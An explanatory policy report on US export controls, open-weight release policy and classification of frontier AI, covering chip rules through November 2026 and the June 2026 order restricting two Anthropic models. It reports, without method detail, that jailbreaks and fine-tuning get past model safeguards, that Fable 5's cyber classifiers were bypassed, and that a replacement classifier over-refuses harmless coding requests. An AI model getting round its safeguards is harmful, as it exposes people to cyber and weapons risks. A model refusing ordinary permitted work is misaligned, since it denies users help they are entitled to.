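# Export Controls, Open-Weight Policy and Classification as Limits on Frontier AI, and Their Costs to Commercial Leadership

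## What each tool controls

Export controls, open-weight release policy and classification are the three main ways a state can keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from its rivals. An export control requires a government licence to transfer certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or people. Open-weight release policy determines which AI models a developer may publish for anyone to download. Classification restricts information to people who have a security clearance and need to see it. These tools are aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the inputs used to make them.

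The United States has used or considered all three tools. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, American technology strategy has for most of a decade relied on keeping a lead by controlling access to the technologies that produce it. In AI, that long meant controlling chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Lawfare described the order as the first American export control on a model rather than on the chips that train it.

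### Four things a state can hold back

A government can try to withhold computing power, the finished model, use of the model, or the knowledge of how to build one. These spread in different ways, and many disputes over the tools arise from those differences.

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which cross borders as freight and end up in buildings that somebody can, at least in principle, inspect. But a company can also use chips without owning them, by renting time on them over the internet. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Chinese companies could still use advanced chips remotely, although American rules restricted the sale of those chips to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access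 to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The licence still covers the export of the chips, but the supply of computing power to those companies triggers the requirement.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture together make up the entire working model, so whoever holds the file can run the model, given enough computing power. Weights can spread when a thief copies them from a developer's servers or when the developer posts them online. Posting them makes the model "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. Özcan, Petropoulos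 and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that no one can recall released weights, and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples) or jailbreaking (wording requests to avoid its refusals). Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control at publication, but thinks export controls can still help if regulators pick the right chokepoints.

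Hosted access lets customers use a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send requests and receive answers but never see the weights or source code. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, sell their frontier models mainly in this form. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, distinguishes access to a capability, which crosses the border, from possession of the technology, which stays in the home country. A provider can screen customers, refuse requests and switch off the service, none of which is possible once strangers have downloaded the weights. Screening is imperfect because users can lie about their identity and location.

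Switching off the service also doesn't recover capabilities that others have already copied through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a massive number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the capability without the weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, have extracted capabilities from its models in this way.

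A model's answers may also be sensitive in themselves. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment, without attempting any jailbreaks. Every model produced, in at least one category, information that would probably need a licence under the State Department's arms-export rules, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The testers built nothing from the answers, so the result is better evidence of what the rules would cover than of whether the material would help a weapons engineer.

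Know-how, the last of the four, covers algorithms, training methods and research findings. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that it deserves separate attention because progress increasingly comes from more efficient algorithms, better design and cheaper ways of running a finished model, as well as from raw computing power. Chatham House accepts that export controls have limited the computing power of Chinese companies, but cites DeepSeek's highly competitive open-weight models as evidence that a laboratory can adapt to the limit. If so, a rival can still advance through know-how when a state guards only its hardware.

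Know-how spreads through papers, conference talks, code and people who change jobs, and export rules don't restrict much of it. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the federal regulation on published material, unclassified technology and software fall outside those rules once they are available to the public without restrictions on further circulation. Posting them on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript or an algorithm sent to foreign co-authors or reviewers, provided that the sender intends it to become public if a journal accepts it.

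The deemed-export rule covers know-how that a laboratory keeps to itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. No equipment has to leave the country, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*. A conversation at a whiteboard could qualify. Naturalised citizens and permanent residents are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, but the exemption has a limited effect because foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the American AI workforce in key technical fields. Just Security suggests that AI laboratories manage the risk with plans like those universities and defence contractors already use, which would include logging the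 use of internal models, screening staff and restricting access to rooms and systems.

### Three tools and who runs them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles export licensing for most commercial technology under the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover all items in the United States, all American-origin items wherever they are, and foreign-made products that contain enough controlled American content or derive directly from certain American technology. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS can also send a single company a confidential letter requiring a licence for a particular product, as it did for Anthropic's models.

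Other agencies hold related powers. The State Department licenses exports of weapons and military technical data, the Treasury runs financial sanctions, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cover nuclear technology and equipment. Commerce alone enforces its own export rules and investigates breaches of them, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights), but the government never enforced it. The rule of November 2026 removed the only general entry for model weights from the control list, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can still restrict a named developer by letter.

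No comparable agency in the United States administers open-weight release policy. The January 2025 control did not cover published weights, and developers have decided for themselves whether to publish. A government could instead ban publication above some level of capability, or allow it with conditions. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Open-weight policy can also restrict the use of foreign models at home. This was in dispute in August 2026, after some administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones.

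Classification is the oldest and least centralised of the tools. President Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* lets the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate classify information. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. Whoever classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage.

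Under the order, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. A training method that a private laboratory develops with its own money does not meet that condition merely because it is powerful. Officials also may not classify information to restrain competition, or classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security.

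The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of government systems, has a newer role that doesn't fit exactly under any of the three tools. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the deadline for defining a threshold at August 1, 2026. The NSA's director decides which models meet that threshold and so become "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Only the test is secret, and the order expressly withholds authority for any mandatory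 licensing of new models.

The table below matches the tools to the four things they might hold back.

| | Chips and computing power | Model weights | Hosted access | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Export licensing** | Yes: shipments and, since November 2026, some large rentals | Unpublished weights, by letter to a named company; no general list entry | Commerce has tried it once; the legal basis is in dispute | Unpublished controlled technology, including its release to foreign nationals at home |
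| **Open-weight release policy** | No | Yes: it settles whether the public gets the file | No: a developer can sell access to a model it never publishes | Only what others learn by studying the file |
| **Classification** | No: it covers information, not goods on sale | Only if the government owns, produces or controls them | Only for a model that is itself classified | Yes, on the same condition; not independent private research |

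Export licensing has the widest reach, but its authority is secure only over hardware and unpublished technology. A release policy applies only to the publication of a model's weights, but it determines whether that happens.

The basic legal difference is that export controls restrict sales to particular recipients, while classification excludes anyone without a clearance, including Americans. When BIS requires a licence to send a chip to China, an American manufacturer can still sell the same chip to a hospital in Ohio. A company can't sell a classified product on the open market at all. Firms therefore lose some foreign customers under export controls, but nearly all customers except the state under classification.

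When a model is hosted, a control on foreigners can affect ordinary American customers much as secrecy would. The June 2026 order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam recounts, so it temporarily disabled the models for everyone, including Americans.

### Three yardsticks

Supporters of these tools often misunderstand one another because they have different results in mind. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology to users, firms and countries. *Adversary access* is a rival state's ability to obtain, use or reproduce a capability. One measure of it is the capability lag, the time a follower needs to match what the leader can already do. *Commercial leadership* is domestic firms' lead in revenue, market share, technical standards and funds to build the next generation of the technology.

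A measure can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, in 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, examined whether American companies should build large AI data centres in the Gulf states. Allowing them to do so helps diffusion. It probably helps commercial leadership too, because switching costs in cloud computing are high and the first supplier may keep the market; people in the industry gave this as one reason for Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42. But it looks worse on adversary access, because a host government with physical access to the machines would find it easier to steal weights and algorithmic secrets, and Chinese intelligence services operate more easily in the Gulf than in the United States.

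Refusal keeps the weights out of reach but gives up the sales, and the customer may buy elsewhere. Saudi Arabia had faced restrictions on buying advanced American chips. According to Carnegie, it was expanding its joint ventures with the Chinese firms Alibaba and SenseTime, and had invested $400 million in the Chinese AI startup Zhipu. This doesn't prove that the restrictions caused the investment, but it does show that Saudi Arabia had other places to spend its money.

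How people weigh delaying rivals against losing markets depends a good deal on how soon they expect AI to transform economies and armies. A Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics found that advocates of tight control often expected abrupt breakthroughs within a few years, in which case even a short delay for a rival may justify large sacrifices. Advocates of diffusion were more likely to expect gradual change over decades, long enough for lost markets to matter and for rivals to catch up anyway. A group between the two wanted to use access as a bargaining tool, selling chips and models to countries such as the Emirates in return for geopolitical and technological concessions.

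## The case for controlling exports of chips

Supporters of chip controls point out that chips are physical goods, which officials can count at a border or in a data centre. The supply of chips also depends on a few companies, which is not true of know-how or published weights. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the AI chips on the open market. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Because this supply chain depends on American technology at many points, US export rules can cover a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a company in Singapore.

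Chip controls can also work even if some chips are smuggled. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of processors, so a few hundred smuggled chips would help a research group but not supply a frontier laboratory. By contrast, anyone who steals one copy of a model's weights has the whole model. Chips also go out of date within a few years, and a rival who obtained the last generation has to find a way to buy the next. Running a model for millions of users takes many chips too, so a shortage limits what a rival can do even with weights it already has.

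The home market, meanwhile, stays open, and American researchers can keep publishing.

The weak point in the export controls is remote rental of chips. For much of the controls' history, officials have found loopholes in existing rules and written new rules to close them.

### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The first rule defined controlled chips by both their processing power and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its restricted chips for China that kept the processing power but had slower connections.

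In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection-speed test with limits on processing power and on processing power per unit of chip area, which brought both chips under control. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) presented the changes as closing loopholes and noted that the press expected further updates at least once a year, a forecast that proved about right. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls on foreign-made products and added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Several more rules followed within weeks, as Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) recounts.

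The most ambitious was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before it left office. Earlier controls had concentrated on China, other adversaries and some countries through which chips might reach them. The Diffusion Rule covered the world and sorted it into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could obtain chips with few limits.
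- Most other countries, among them India, Brazil, Switzerland and the Emirates, faced national caps. The basic allowance came to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country through 2027, and approved companies could buy more.
- China and other countries under a US arms embargo could get almost nothing.

The reasoning was that a chip sold to any country can be resold or rented out, so under a rule aimed only at China, Chinese buyers could still get access to chips through any other country. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, some buyers in the top tier had to certify that they would not transfer computing power outside the favoured countries, including by renting it over the internet. The rule also contained the control on closed models' weights that the government never enforced.

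The rule failed because it was too broad. Its caps applied even to friendly countries that had done nothing wrong, and Morrison Foerster record protests from industry, partners and allies. In formal comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) pointed out that an AI server also contains many ordinary chips, such as power management chips, so a cap on AI processors would also reduce sales for the makers of those parts. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the replacement took 18 months.

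The US government changed its mind more than once about which chips China could buy. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 limits. It had much less processing power than the H100 but plenty of fast memory, which suits running a trained model. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July it agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

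President Trump then announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a far more powerful chip, with 25% going to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS would now review such licence applications case by case instead of presuming they should be refused. Under the rule, a seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The exports may not divert factory capacity from American orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

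The H200 decision is hard to reconcile with the case for hardware controls. If China's shortage of computing power preserves the American lead, selling China one chip for every two sold at home reduces that lead. The conditions on these sales protect American buyers from shortages but do little to limit China's total supply.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips abroad. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully buy chips barred from export to China and rent them to a Chinese company. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, names Alibaba, ByteDance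 and Tencent as companies that such data centres could supply.

The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 ended that freedom for large rentals. It took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual advance notice and comment. The rule has four main parts.

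A new section of the regulations, § 744.24, requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent out significant computing power to Chinese and similar customers. These customers are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. The requirement applies when the supplier has "knowledge" of that use. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by declining to ask.

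"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That threshold is a small fraction of a frontier training cluster and well below the 2,048 H800 chips that DeepSeek reported using to train its 2024 V3 model. The rule therefore covers substantial rentals for running models as well as for training them. This fits its stated purpose, since the Bureau of Industry and Security cites both uses and says that the resulting models could support weapons development and cyber-espionage. As chips improve, fewer will be needed to reach the threshold, and about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200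 chips already do.

Operators can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the count covers "linked data centres", sites that share resources and balance workloads as a single system. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't help either, because the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

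If a data centre begins supplying a Chinese company above the threshold after the chips are sold, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if someone else bought the chips. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions", in the rule's words. Morrison Foerster think some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier rentals could be challenged.

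BIS will review applications case by case, so none of this amounts to a ban. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or videos for social media users, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of the end user. The rule describes the five as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no such licence if they are reported to the government. Stan (2026) describes this reporting as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access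 to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and order them from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded with checks for foundries and for the companies that package finished chips. Unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list, these companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. For designers in countries that face a licence requirement for AI chips, the November rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption, so more of these orders will need the US government's permission.

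BIS formally repealed most of the 2025 Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and caps. According to Morrison Foerster, two parts survive: a licence exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the rule covering advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The second matters more, because without it a licence requirement could miss many chips that never pass through the United States.

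In effect, the administration replaced a cap on chip exports to most of the world with a licence requirement for five countries and scrutiny of customers everywhere else.

### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Johor, the state next to Singapore, orders 4,000 H200 chips. It plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory that trains language models.

The seller needs a licence to ship any of the 4,000 chips because Malaysia is one of the five named countries and the buyer has no American parent. The seller would need one even if every customer were a Malaysian bank.

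The laboratory triggers the other requirement. Its 1,000 chips amount to 15.8 million TPP, above the 12 million threshold, so a seller who knows about the rental needs a licence on that ground too. This is also true if the laboratory rents through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule depends on the ultimate parent. If the data centre signs the laboratory as a customer a year after the chips arrive, the data centre must get the licence.

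Small changes to the facts alter the result:

| Change to the example | Licence to ship to Malaysia | Licence to serve the Chinese customer |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory rents 500 chips | Yes | No: 7.9 million TPP is below the threshold |
| It rents 500 here and 500 at a linked site | Yes | Yes: the two sites count together |
| The data centre has an American parent | No, subject to reporting | Yes |
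| The customer is a Chinese retailer running only product recommendations | Yes | No: recommender systems are exempt |

This case resembles a real one. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba. Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing the chips themselves on to China, which is more serious than renting them out and was already illegal without a licence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

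On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Malaysia's investment agency then advised data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

### Who supports the controls

Support in Congress is strong, and much of it predates the Megaspeed affair. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, arguing that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the existing ones. The House has passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Senators have proposed tracking chips after sale, letting Congress review licences for sales to China, and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. The last proposal follows from the chokepoint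 argument, which fails if another country in the supply chain keeps selling.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said it would help protect America's lead, and that the most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of Nvidia's newest products but less true of the H200, which BIS had been willing to license for China since January.

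The administration calls the rental control a logical extension of existing rules, because BIS already required a licence to send these chips to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary. If the worry is what a Chinese laboratory can compute, it makes little sense to stop the laboratory from owning a server in Johor but let it rent one there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

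### Are these the right countries?

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule includes no country-by-country evidence for choosing those five countries. A country can have a busy port and many data centres without tolerating smuggling.

The Megaspeed case partly answers this for South-East Asia. The blacklisted companies operate in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials raided the local subsidiary's office and found empty server racks, which suggests that the chips were never installed there. The case does not explain the choice of Brazil.

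The governments concerned have mostly avoided confrontation. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. Singapore defended its record and began discussing how its companies could keep "trusted access" to chips.

That last request points to another complaint, that the rule favours American business. Garekar describes a two-tier market in Singapore, where local data centres need licences for their chips while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. Washington partly intends this, because American firms are easier to supervise and they keep the business. Even with the exemption, an American cloud company in Singapore would still need a licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese laboratory.

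Malaysia has the most at stake. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers might struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". That is one unnamed person's guess, but it gives an idea of how much of the boom may have depended on Chinese demand.

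Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply with US rules on AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The minister also asked Washington to clarify how the rules apply to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, but refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing there and producing chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

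### Can the government enforce them?

Bureaucracy Times also asks whether new licences will achieve more than better enforcement of the old ones would have. The rental control fairly clearly will, because enforcement could not have stopped rentals that were legal. The objection is stronger against the five-country licences, because moving controlled chips from Malaysia to China without permission was already an offence. The new licences add a check before the chips leave, when BIS can still refuse, but this helps only if its officials can tell an honest buyer from a front company.

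The Megaspeed investigation is a discouraging example of slow enforcement. In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The following month, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Megaspeed was blacklisted 17 months later. The departments offered this history as a defence against the charge of delay. It does show that Commerce was paying attention, but also how long a suspect company can stay off the blacklist after inspectors have visited.

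A shortage of inspectors may not have been the main problem. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China during a fragile trade truce.

Enforcement abroad also depends on cooperation. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its inquiry into servers, despite repeated requests. Basic records can also be wrong. Three of the blacklisted companies were listed under Malaysia, but Malaysian officials said that one of them, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, was neither a company nor a data-centre tenant there.

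The rule compensates for limited capacity by shifting much of the work to others. Chip sellers, data centres and foundries must investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. Governments also have a reason to help, because Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. These threats will probably influence Malaysia, whose largest foreign investor is the United States. But China is its second largest, roughly level with Singapore, and the customers Washington wants Malaysian data centres to turn away are Chinese.

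## The case for licensing access to models

A rival can gain a lot from an American model without owning any advanced chips. It can buy hosted access under a false name and use the answers to plan a cyberattack, or collect enough of them to train its own model through distillation. If it steals the weights, it needs chips to run them, but far fewer than the developer needed for training. Supporters of model licensing therefore argue that the government should decide who may hold the most capable models and, in a stronger version, who may use them.

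Hosted models also look easier to control than chips in that the provider keeps control after the sale, while the seller of a chip has little say over it once it reaches a data centre in Johor. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) treats the provider's continuing control as the main difference between hosted models and technology that a company sells and hands over.

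The United States has tried licensing models twice. The January 2025 rule covered only weights, while the June 2026 order restricted the use of two named models for 18 days.

### Classification 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also capped chip exports to most of the world, added model weights to the Commerce Control List under the code 4E091. It required a licence to send any country the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations.

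BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Outsiders can often find or work out a model's architecture and code, but producing the weights takes months of training on thousands of advanced chips. BIS thought even one leak could be extremely dangerous, so it planned to refuse most license applications.

Companies from the 18 close allies in the rule's top tier could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. Companies from the United States and those allies could also let their foreign employees work with the weights.

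The rule used computing power as a stand-in for capability. For a given design, more training computation generally produces a better model. Developers also set their computation budget in advance, so they could tell before training began whether they would need a licence. But better training methods produce stronger models from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable models. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

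Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks.

BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal them. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. If the best open model performed as well as a typical model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence, even though it exceeded the original limit.

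The rule put no new restrictions on hosted access. BIS wanted foreign customers to keep using the best American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. Some accounts describe the original rule as rescinded in 2025, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found in May 2026 that it was still legally in effect. When the government decided to restrict a model in June 2026, it had a published control on model weights, but it had promised not to use that control, which would not have covered hosted access.

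### The order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

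Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Politico, as cited by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described a tense 24 hours of calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. According to the Harvard Law Review, this included everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States also lost access.

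The letter took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Checking nationality would have taken more than a question on the login page, because Anthropic would have had to know who was behind each request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many companies build models into their own coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents. A single corporate account might pass on requests from employees in a dozen countries.

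Rozenshtein (2026) warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring foreign employees from the weights could also slow the repair by keeping out some of the researchers needed for it.

The order went well beyond the 2025 rule:

| | Classification 4E091 | Order to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **What needed a licence** | Transfers of unpublished weights | Foreign access to two named models, including hosted access |
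| **What triggered it** | More than 10^26 training operations | Officials' judgement of the risk from those models |
| **Close allies** | Easier terms for 18 countries | No easier terms |
| **Developer's foreign staff** | Exempt at American and close allies' companies | Barred without a licence until 26 June (Mythos 5) and 30 June (Fable 5) |
| **Notice** | Published rule, with four months to comply | Letter to one company, effective at once |

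According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick based the order on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about exports that might help foreign military intelligence. A customer with employees in Canada soon challenged the order in court.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted some of the restrictions. Approved organisations and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to it, but Fable 5 remained restricted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of approved organisations at more than 100, made up of American companies and federal agencies.

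The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That order is understandable, because officials could review a list of 100 organisations but could not vet Fable 5's users, who Anthropic said numbered in the hundreds of millions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose any malicious use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

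Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, though it refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will set aside computing power and staff for joint testing.

The government therefore got from Anthropic much of what a licensing system would provide, including advance testing and reports of misuse. But it got them from only one company, and it has published no standard that another company could use to know what to expect.

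### What the government and Anthropic said

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had acted reluctantly. Sacks considered any bypass serious because only the safeguards kept Fable 5's public users from accessing the abilities of Mythos 5.

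Other officials gave similar accounts. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort". Another told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to delay the release and that the company had declined. Lawfare repeats this claim, which rests on that one unnamed official. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the decision came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does such evaluations. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

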